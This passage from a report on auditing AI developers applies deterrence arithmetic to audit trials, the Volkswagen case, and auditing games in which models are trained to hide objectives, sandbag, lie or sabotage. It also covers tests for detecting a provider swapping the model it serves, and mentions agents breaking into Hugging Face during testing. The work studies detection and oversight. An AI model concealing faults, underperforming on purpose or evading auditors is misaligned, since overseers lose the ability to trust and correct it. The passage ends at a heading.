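- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

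Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between audit and recheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
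| Recheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the rechecks found 59% of plants above it. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. On average, auditors still reported slightly less pollution than the rechecks found, so there is no sign that they had begun to exaggerate pollution to look strict.

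In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is strong evidence that an auditor's terms of employment matter more than its reputation for integrity. A scheme that vets auditors carefully but lets clients choose and pay them would leave the main problem in place.

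The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, but this compares results over time, not between randomly assigned groups. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. An auditor who is paid more but never rechecked can keep the money and still report inaccurately, and one who is rechecked but still depends on clients for work benefits from a reputation for leniency.

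More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. Among plants not receiving extra government inspections, average pollution about six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern well. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Accurate audits therefore raised the expected loss mainly for extreme polluters. The size of the effect is less certain, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Limiting the influence of the highest readings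 reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year under either set of rules, even though they could be closed for not filing. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file under the old rules. Better terms for auditors have little effect on a plant that never lets one in, so the trial does not solve the problem of refusal.

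### More visits, chosen at random

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat, of visits by the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, describes the design. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 received enough visits to meet the legal minimum. Each had one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The extra visits were assigned at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them. The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections.

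Compliance rose only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random visits went mostly to cleaner plants and found fewer extreme violators. The regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for anything less than an extreme violation, so an average plant had little to fear from an extra visit.

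Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's choices. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator still had poor information about which plants were dirty, and in the model, better monitoring would cut emissions further.

This result is compatible with the theory's advice to inspect at random, because random selection does not require equal odds. An inspector can give the riskiest sites a much higher chance of a visit and still keep the draw secret. Discretion worked well in Gujarat because the regulator knew something about the plants and, on this evidence, used that knowledge to pursue polluters. Discretion would be more dangerous if the inspector wanted to spare a favoured company.

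### A product that passed its official tests

The Volkswagen case is a useful addition to these trials because the company is very large and has skilled engineers and lawyers. Its diesel cars passed the official laboratory test required before they could be sold in the United States. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and another emitted five to 20 times the limit, though both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road as well.

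After the road tests, Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The cheating involved about 11 million cars worldwide. By 2020, fines, settlements, repairs and buybacks had cost the company more than €30 billion.

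Official tests covered every model, so q was 1, but d was close to zero because Volkswagen knew the test conditions. A grant of well under $100,000 paid for the road tests, which raised d and needed no permission, since anyone can buy or rent a car.

Volkswagen eventually lost an enormous amount, but the prospect of such a loss did not deter it from cheating. If it had expected to gain €3 billion by cheating and lose €30 billion if caught, cheating would have looked profitable only if the company thought the chance of being caught was below 10%. Or it may have expected a much smaller penalty. A heavy loss deters only a company that expects it. One case can't show how often large companies cheat, and the public hears only about the ones that are caught.

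### What carries over to a few very large AI companies

The auditor trial in Gujarat is the most relevant of these experiments to AI. Auditors of textile dyers and of AI developers both have a reason to please a client whose next contract they need. The pressure is probably stronger in AI, because an evaluator of the most capable models has only a handful of possible clients and can't easily replace one it has offended. This is a strong case for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor.

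Copying the rest of the reform would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, enough to assign them by lottery and rank them by accuracy. Few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model, and a ranking of three auditors would give little information. Rechecks would also have to be more frequent. If an auditor completes four audits a year and a second team repeats each with a probability of 20%, the auditor has a 41% chance of avoiding a recheck all year. It would be better to repeat a sample of the individual tests within every audit.

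A recheck also needs something that two teams can measure in the same way. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions on an archived version of a model, much as a college can take another water sample. A judgement about whether a model would deceive its users is much harder to recheck, because two careful teams may disagree. Paying auditors to agree with the recheck would encourage them to give the conventional answer in such cases, so accuracy bonuses should probably apply only to measurements.

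The researchers who ran the trials give conflicting advice on how long an auditor should stay with one company. Olken suggests that frequent rotation may be best, because bribery becomes easier as auditors and officials get to know one another. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments seem right for AI, because auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. A separate team could do the rechecks to limit the risk of auditors growing too close to the developer.

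There are so few leading developers that a regulator could audit all of them without using a lottery to choose among companies. The lesson from the second Gujarat trial therefore applies to choosing models, dates and records within each company. Every internal system should have some chance of selection, and the systems whose failure would do the most harm should have a much higher chance.

The effect sizes from these trials do not carry over to AI developers. They are averages over hundreds of villages or plants, where cutting theft by a third is a success. If one of five AI developers goes on concealing a dangerous problem, good behaviour by the other four may not make up for it. A trial on five companies would not be convincing either, because chance differences between them would obscure the effect of audits. The sums at stake are also far larger than a village road budget, and a big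 company has many more places to move a violation once auditors start looking for it.

Researchers can run a close equivalent of a road test on a publicly sold AI model by using it as ordinary customers do, without telling the developer, and comparing its behaviour with how it behaved in the official audit. This would not have worked for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were running inside the company's own testing environment, which customers could not use.

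## Experiments on how much auditors find at each level of access

Measuring the detection probability d requires knowing in advance which violations exist. AI researchers do this with auditing games, in which one team builds a hidden fault into a model and another team tries to find it. Comparing the success rates of searchers with different kinds of access gives a rough idea of how much each kind helps.

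### The search for a hidden objective

Later experiments followed the design of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of an automated scorer, so that it pursued high scores instead of good answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth had only the model's API, the interface through which software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs. Goyal and colleagues note that auditors found the objective with access to the weights and training data, but not with API access alone.

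Direct questioning had a 0% success rate in this game, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), so the API team could not simply ask the model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents later played the same game with a chat window, tools for interpreting the model's activations and a search engine for its training data. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search engine were the key to winning, which suggests that the API team was also held back by lacking them, since an API provides neither.

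A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents with the same access raised the figure to 42%, because a single agent tended to fixate on its first idea. An estimate of d therefore needs to include how much work the auditors did as well as what they could see. Anthropic developed the agents on this same game, so both percentages may overstate the agents' ability.

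The original game can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because API-only access excluded both. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what auditors can find with the weights but not the data. Its method uses the weights to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On a public reconstruction of Marks's model, questioning revealed 16 of the model's 52 biases with the add-on and two without it. Even with the add-on, the model never stated the objective behind those biases.

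### Models that underperform on purpose

Marks's teams examined only one model, and it had the kind of problem they were looking for, so the game could not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a benign model. The UK's AI Security Institute included benign models in its own game, played between two of its teams. The other models were "sandbagging", which means doing worse on a test than they could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. It had a trial round and a harder final round, each with two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and the auditors had to say which were which.

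| Stage | Time | What the auditors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial round | 40 person-hours | Read transcripts, write prompts | Missed one of the two underperforming models |
| Final round, phase one | 160 person-hours | The same, and read activations | One of five models classified correctly |
| Final round, phase two (same models) | 80 person-hours | The same, and fine-tune the models | Two of five classified correctly |

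Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The final round took 240 person-hours, or three people working full time for two weeks. Some outside evaluators have had less time than that with a real model.

In phase one, the auditors missed one underperforming model and accused all three benign ones. The opposing team had given some models harmless odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made innocent transcripts look suspicious. The auditors also used probes, small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tasks. But the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors had trouble deciding how much to trust the scores.

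Fine-tuning helped auditors most. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. An auditor trying to prove concealment would therefore need more evidence, but the restored score is enough for one who only wants to know how dangerous a model is.

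Taylor and colleagues reasonably decline to give detection rates because they had only ten models and one team of auditors. In phase one, the auditors caught one of two guilty models, which is compatible with any detection rate d from about 1% to 99% at the 95% confidence level. Three false alarms out of three would suggest a false alarm rate of at least 29%, but the opposing team had designed those models to provoke false alarms.

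Shenoy and colleagues later applied their add-on to the two underperforming models. It produced a claim of underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models that did not underperform. An auditor who treated one such response as proof would make many false accusations. The rate over many responses is more useful, since it was higher for these two models than for any of the others, but two models are too few to set a reliable cut-off.

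### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and each can audit a given model only once before it knows the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent that can audit the same model repeatedly. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to disclose it. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

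| Tools available to the agent | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | Black-box, with control over the raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| Chat and the best white-box tool, as Shenoy and colleagues report it | White-box | 44% |
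| Chat and Shenoy and colleagues' add-on | White-box | 59% |

Deeper access did not reliably help. Some white-box tools lowered the success rate because the agent followed false leads instead of asking its own questions. With the honesty tool, for example, models often admitted to faults they did not have. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the best alternative to their add-on, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best black-box tool. By that figure, the add-on has almost no advantage over methods that don't use the weights.

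This may reflect the agent's limits more than the value of white-box access. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of their tools. An auditor using one of today's leading models might learn much more from the same activations. *AuditBench* therefore doesn't show that auditors can do without access to the weights.

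The term "black-box" also covers different kinds of access here. In the most successful method, a second model writes many opening passages and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Customers of closed models usually can't do this. The 35.5% figure is therefore a better guide to what an auditor could find through a public chat service, and the 58.0% figure to what an auditor could find if the developer opened up the interface but kept the weights private.

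Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The choice of target model therefore made almost as much difference as the choice of tools. Because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the results don't include a false alarm rate. An agent that must make ten guesses would make ten wrong ones about a model with no hidden behaviour.

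### When outputs are enough

Two experiments from 2026 that relied on a model's outputs reached nearly opposite results. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited 32 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Twenty-four had a planted flaw, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients. The auditor could only submit patient data and read the prediction. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, or 96% (95% confidence interval: 80% to 99%).

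It also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of the models without a planted flaw. If any reported problem counts as an accusation, the false alarm rate a is 87.5%. Even if d were 100%, d − a would be only 0.125. With the stakes in the running example, auditors would then have to examine at least 80% of releases.

Auditors can greatly reduce the share of releases to examine by checking the first problem they list against the model's actual behaviour. The planted flaw came first on the auditor's list in 68 of the 72 audits. In models without a planted flaw, the first problem listed passed the check in only six of 24 audits. If auditors accuse only when the first problem passes, d is about 94% and a is 25%, and the share of releases to examine falls to about 14%. This rule was chosen after the results were known, so a fresh test might well give worse figures. The check requires more queries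 but no further access.

Lamerton and Roger tested language models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician that showed only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who did not know which politician it was never detected the loyalty with any of five standard black-box techniques, even when they knew the circumstances. Once they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others scored far lower. The techniques raised no false alarms on the original models, which had not been trained to have the loyalty.

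The difference probably comes from how much there was to search. The stroke models take 25 inputs, and the auditor's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report. A script that looked for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. Loading the weights hardly helped in such a small space. On two of the models without flaws, it raised the accuracy of the auditor's description from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is perfect. A language model accepts any text, so auditors may never find the trigger.

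Access to the training data avoids that problem. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor random samples of 100 training conversations, and it picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data. At that rate, by the sampling formula for inspections, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The monitor's accuracy fell as the planted examples became rarer, and a real training set would be far larger and might contain a much smaller share of such examples.

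The most encouraging result concerns models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who spent up to two hours on the results classified all five models correctly. With the same access and test data, the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual conversations was lost among thousands of others. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

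### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues ask whether an auditor can make up for missing access with other resources. They simulate the auditor with a probe trained on examples with known answers. They vary how much of the audited model the probe sees, how many queries it gets, and how many parameters it has, using the parameter count to represent the auditor's computing power. They repeat each combination 64 times and map which combinations perform equally well.

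The first task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and measured the probe's average error. Access to the models' internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for medium and large probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them can estimate it from those alone.

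In the second task, a dishonest developer answers some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. Detecting whether the developer has swapped the whole model is a separate problem. Goyal and colleagues measure success here with the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

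With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a substituted answer looks like any other. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output (a layer is one stage of the model's calculation) added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details that later layers discard, which would help the probe detect that an answer belongs to another query. Together, these additions raised the average AUROC to about 0.69, which is still far too low for reliable detection. With access beyond the predictions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

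The third task is closest to an audit of a modern AI system. The probe had to recognise lies by four language models with public weights and between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In the main test, the models had received instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts, and the probe did not see those instructions. The average AUROC depended on access and on the number of transcripts available to the auditor:

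| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to activations from one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Each further layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less, so a developer could provide nearly all of the benefit by sharing activations from a single layer, which exposes far less than sharing the full weights. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the AUROC by at most 0.035.

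The benefit also varied between models. The AUROC from the text of the replies alone was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so full access helped much more with Mistral's. For Mistral's model, more transcripts could also make up for missing layers. A rule that set the required access by testing one model could be too strict or too lenient for another.

These results hold only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know an answer when the person asking has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind but 0.67 on the others. For one kind, in which the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, it was 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than chance. More training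 data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and more access did the same for some kinds, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the familiar lies.

An auditor looking for concealment usually doesn't know what form the lie will take, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. Goyal and colleagues tested one kind of probe, and a better method might score higher with the same resources. But their result shows that a high score on a standard test can be a very poor guide to how well a probe detects an unfamiliar deception.

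### From AUROC to a detection probability

An AUROC cannot replace d, the detection probability, in the deterrence condition. It averages performance over every possible cut-off score, including ones no auditor would use because they would lead to accusing half of all innocent developers. In contrast, d depends on the one cut-off the auditor sets by deciding how many false alarms to accept.

The conversion is simple if suspicion scores for innocent and guilty cases follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier cut-off example. Let Φ(x) be the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse.

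1. The AUROC gives the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations: √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). For an AUROC of 0.90 this is 1.81.
2. The chosen false alarm rate gives the cut-off. If auditors accept 5%, it lies 1.64 standard deviations above the centre of the innocent curve.
3. The detection probability is the share of the guilty curve above the cut-off. Here that is Φ(1.81 − 1.64), or about 57%.

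In one line:

**d = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(a))**

The curves in the earlier example, two standard deviations apart, correspond to an AUROC of 0.92. Applied to Goyal and colleagues' results, the formula gives these detection probabilities:

| Task and access | AUROC | d if a = 1% | d if a = 5% | d if a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers, predictions only | 0.50 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar lies, full access | 0.67 | 4% | 15% | 25% |
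| Familiar lies, text only, Mistral's model | 0.78 | 11% | 29% | 42% |
| Familiar lies, 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 | 30% | 57% | 70% |
| Familiar lies, 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 72% | 90% | 95% |

At an AUROC of 0.90, an auditor who accepts only one false alarm in 100 would miss about 70% of the lies. Raising the AUROC to 0.98 more than doubles d at that false alarm rate. For unfamiliar lies with a = 5%, d − a is about 0.10, which barely meets the minimum for deterrence in the running example even if auditors examine every release.

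The table's figures depend on the bell-curve assumption. For example, a detector that scores half of all guilty cases above every innocent case, but can't tell the other half from innocent ones, has an AUROC of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it catches just over half of the guilty cases, while the bell-curve formula gives 8.5% for the same AUROC. Researchers who want their results to inform audit design should therefore report the detection rate d at a few low false alarm rates alongside the AUROC.

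Goyal and colleagues score individual replies, but an audit has to judge the whole model. If the detector falsely flags 5% of honest replies and auditors accuse the developer after a single flag, they have a 64% chance of accusing an honest model's developer after 20 replies.

Counting alarms works better if the auditors know how often the detector flags honest replies. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its replies, and auditors run 1,000 of them through the best detector in the table, which wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. An honest model would set off about 50 alarms and the lying model about 58, but chance alone typically moves the count by seven. If the auditors accept a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest model, they will catch the lying one only about a third of the time. With 10,000 replies, they would catch it about 99% of the time. An auditor with a good detector may therefore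 gain more from extra queries than from deeper access, as long as the lies are of a familiar kind and the detector's errors are independent.

### Planted faults and real ones

All of these estimates come from faults that researchers created, and a real fault could be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes a small part of a model, and that the change is fairly easy to read from the model's activations. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The auditors in most of these games also knew that there was probably a fault to find, and sometimes knew what kind. Auditors of a commercial model start without that knowledge and may stop looking sooner.

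Other features of the games make the faults harder to find than real ones. The researchers usually trained their models not to confess, and the UK institute's model builders were trying to beat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, whereas their models had no need to reason about it. But they caution that models like theirs may respond to fine-tuning more readily than a model with its own motive for underperforming.

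The right comparison depends on what the developer has done. If it found a problem and said nothing, auditors face an ordinary, undisguised fault, and the test on Anthropic's overt saboteurs may be a fair guide. If it retrained the model to pass the audit, it is in the same position as the institute's model builders, and auditors should expect to do much worse. A single value of d for "concealment" would not distinguish these cases.

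Another weakness is that most of the models in the games were versions of Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, which are far less capable than the closed models auditors now have to examine. A stronger model may be better at recognising a test. Auditors also have stronger AI tools, and no experiment has measured which change matters more.

None of the experiments gave auditors a company's internal records or access to its staff. Marks's game and its replay came closest by including training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documents and logs to their framework, but nobody has yet planted a cover-up in a company's records and counted how many auditors found it. So d has not been measured for the kind of access most likely to show that a developer knew about a problem.

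## Tests of whether the model inspected is the model in use

The auditors in the experiments above knew they were examining the right model, but an auditor of a closed model may not. If the developer can show auditors one model and give customers another, the chance of finding a violation in the model customers use is close to zero, however good the tests are.

*Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis on audits of deceptive companies, gives two examples of evaluators and the public seeing different things. In 2025 Meta released one version of its Llama 4 model but entered another, tuned to please human voters, in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. Researchers also found that the data service TikTok offers them left out some videos that were on its website and greatly understated engagement with videos. Godinot makes no claim about either company's intentions.

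### Why answers to known questions prove little

Suppose an auditor sends a developer a list of questions, then checks that the answers satisfy the rule under audit and look like the output of a believable model, meaning one that the auditor could reasonably expect for the task. Godinot calls the set of believable models the auditor's "prior". A developer that knows the prior can always return answers that pass both checks, because at least one believable model must satisfy the rule. If none did, the auditor could fail the developer without asking anything.

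The theorem implies that a better statistical test doesn't help if it uses only public knowledge. The auditor has to know something that the developer doesn't. But the theorem assumes that the developer can recognise every audit question and sees them all before answering, which Godinot describes as the worst case. An auditor whose questions look like those of ordinary customers is in a better position.

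*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), which Godinot wrote with Jade Garcia Bourrée and others, examines what an auditor gains from a private set of questions with known correct answers. The audits test whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, treats two groups of people equally. A company that alters its classifier's answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong. The auditor flags the company if its error rate exceeds a set tolerance.

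How well this works depends on the questions. If the correct answers already treat both groups equally, the auditor cannot catch the alteration, because making the answers look fair doesn't make them less accurate. If making them look fair would use up the whole tolerance for error, the auditor is certain to catch it.

Godinot tested the method with up to 5,000 labelled examples. For a classifier that recognises smiles in photographs, the amount of unfairness a company could hide fell to zero as the auditor used more examples. In the other three tests, one on high cheekbones and two on employment, a company could still hide some. It is usually clear whether someone is smiling, but people disagree about who has high cheekbones, and a company can use that disagreement to hide unfairness. People probably also disagree about many questions in AI safety, such as whether a reply is manipulative.

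The thesis also considers a developer that changes its model after the audit but keeps the old answers to every question the auditor asked. If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions limits the later change better than choosing them at random, because the auditor cannot infer any answer from the others. For example, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the auditor has checked the decisions for 10% of each group, the developer could still shift the difference by up to 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. These results are for classifiers, but large language models are also very flexible, so their auditors should not expect a better guarantee from questions alone.

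### Comparing the inspected model with the public one

If the model is on public sale, the auditor can compare the answers customers get with those of the model it inspected, which is the equivalent of Volkswagen's road test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such comparisons. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If answers from different sources match at fewer positions than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

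Gao and colleagues tested for altered models using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The median detection rate was 77.4% across several alterations, including quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 services that host Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, compared with the one or two false alarms expected by chance.

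The test was much weaker against the mildest loss of numerical precision. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three quarters of the time. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, even when that data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

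A provider that uses a substitute model for only some of its answers is harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when 20% of answers came from a quantized version, this test flagged the provider no more often than its 5% false alarm rate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative test for such mixtures, which checks how each answer ranks among answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test uses ordinary questions so that the provider can't single out the auditor's requests.

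Honest providers complicate both tests. They run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow or which standing instructions to add. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore use a broader null hypothesis, that the answers come from the claimed model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Their test has three steps:

1. Score each answer by how unlikely it is under the claimed model.
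2. Correct for any shift that affects the whole batch, since an honest change of settings tends to move all the answers together.
3. Count the answers that are still extremely unlikely, and flag the provider if there are more than the legitimate configurations would produce.

With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a provider replaced a tenth of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues adapted the two earlier tests and calibrated them to the same range of honest settings, but those tests detected none of these substitutions in the main comparison.

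The new test also largely failed in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. It caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. In at least 79% of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own standing instructions. A positive result therefore shows that the answers differ, but the auditor still has to find out why.

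The main difficulty with closed models is that only the developer has the weights these tests use as a reference. An auditor with grey-box access could use the inspected model's token probabilities to score answers collected from the public service, but the auditor would need the probabilities of all possible tokens. When Mei and colleagues kept only those of the 20 most likely tokens, detection in one test with long answers fell from 69% to 8%.

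Auditors without internal access can check whether a service has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only a model's answers to test the null hypothesis that its parameters are the same on two dates. The test could reveal that a model was swapped after an audit, but legitimate updates would also trigger it.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares closed models from unofficial resellers with the official versions. It found, for instance, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's. It also states that passing such a test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions. Two models that differ only when someone enters a rare trigger would almost certainly pass. These tests also don't address a developer that swaps individual answers during the audit. Goyal and colleagues'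 probes detected such swaps poorly at every level of access.

### A game between a fine-tuner and an auditor

Most substitution tests treat the altered model as fixed. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, July 2026), the provider instead chooses the alteration with the auditor's test in mind. In the paper's example, a company that charges by the token fine-tunes a model to give longer answers and profits from the change until the auditor detects it.

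The auditor reads the answers one at a time and keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answers so far under the altered model divided by their probability under the original. To keep the false alarm rate a at or below 5%, it raises the alarm only when the ratio reaches 1/a, or 20. The average number of answers this takes is roughly

**ln(1/a) / KL**

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that each answer adds to the logarithm of the ratio. If KL is 0.1, the auditor needs about 30 answers. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises this to about 46, which gives the provider half as much time again to profit. In equilibrium, the provider chooses the alteration with the highest gain per unit of KL, and the auditor tests for that alteration.

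In the experiment, the auditor knew the original model and the provider's incentive but had not seen the altered model, so it trained its own version with the same incentive and tested for that version. With Qwen3-8B, a model with public weights and 8 billion parameters, the auditor detected the alteration after an average of 1.08 answers. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, detection took 4.4 to 6.6 answers on average, with false alarm rates of 1% to 6%.

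These conditions were very favourable to the auditor. Every trial used the same prompt, "Once upon a time", and answer length is easy to observe. An auditor of a closed model would not have the original weights and might guess the developer's motive wrongly. But in one respect the game is harder on the auditor than a real audit regime, because a provider that is caught stops profiting but pays no penalty. If the fine were larger than the profit the provider expected to make before detection, the provider would do better not to change the model.

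### Committing to one set of weights

Auditors can require the developer to prove which model is running, rather than infer it from the model's answers. The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs its file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash. If the developer later shows an auditor a file, the auditor can hash it and check whether the result matches the published string.

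A match between the inspected file's hash and the one the developer published proves that the developer had this exact file when it published the hash. It doesn't show that customers are using the file, or that the developer has no other models. The hash also covers only what is in the file, so the developer has to publish separate hashes of the model's standing instructions and safety filters.

Computing a hash takes little time because the computer reads the file only once. At one gigabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes, so model size is hardly an obstacle. Routine engineering causes more difficulty, since changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. A developer that compresses its model to run it more cheaply needs a way to show that the compressed version came from the committed one.

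### Enclaves that attest what ran

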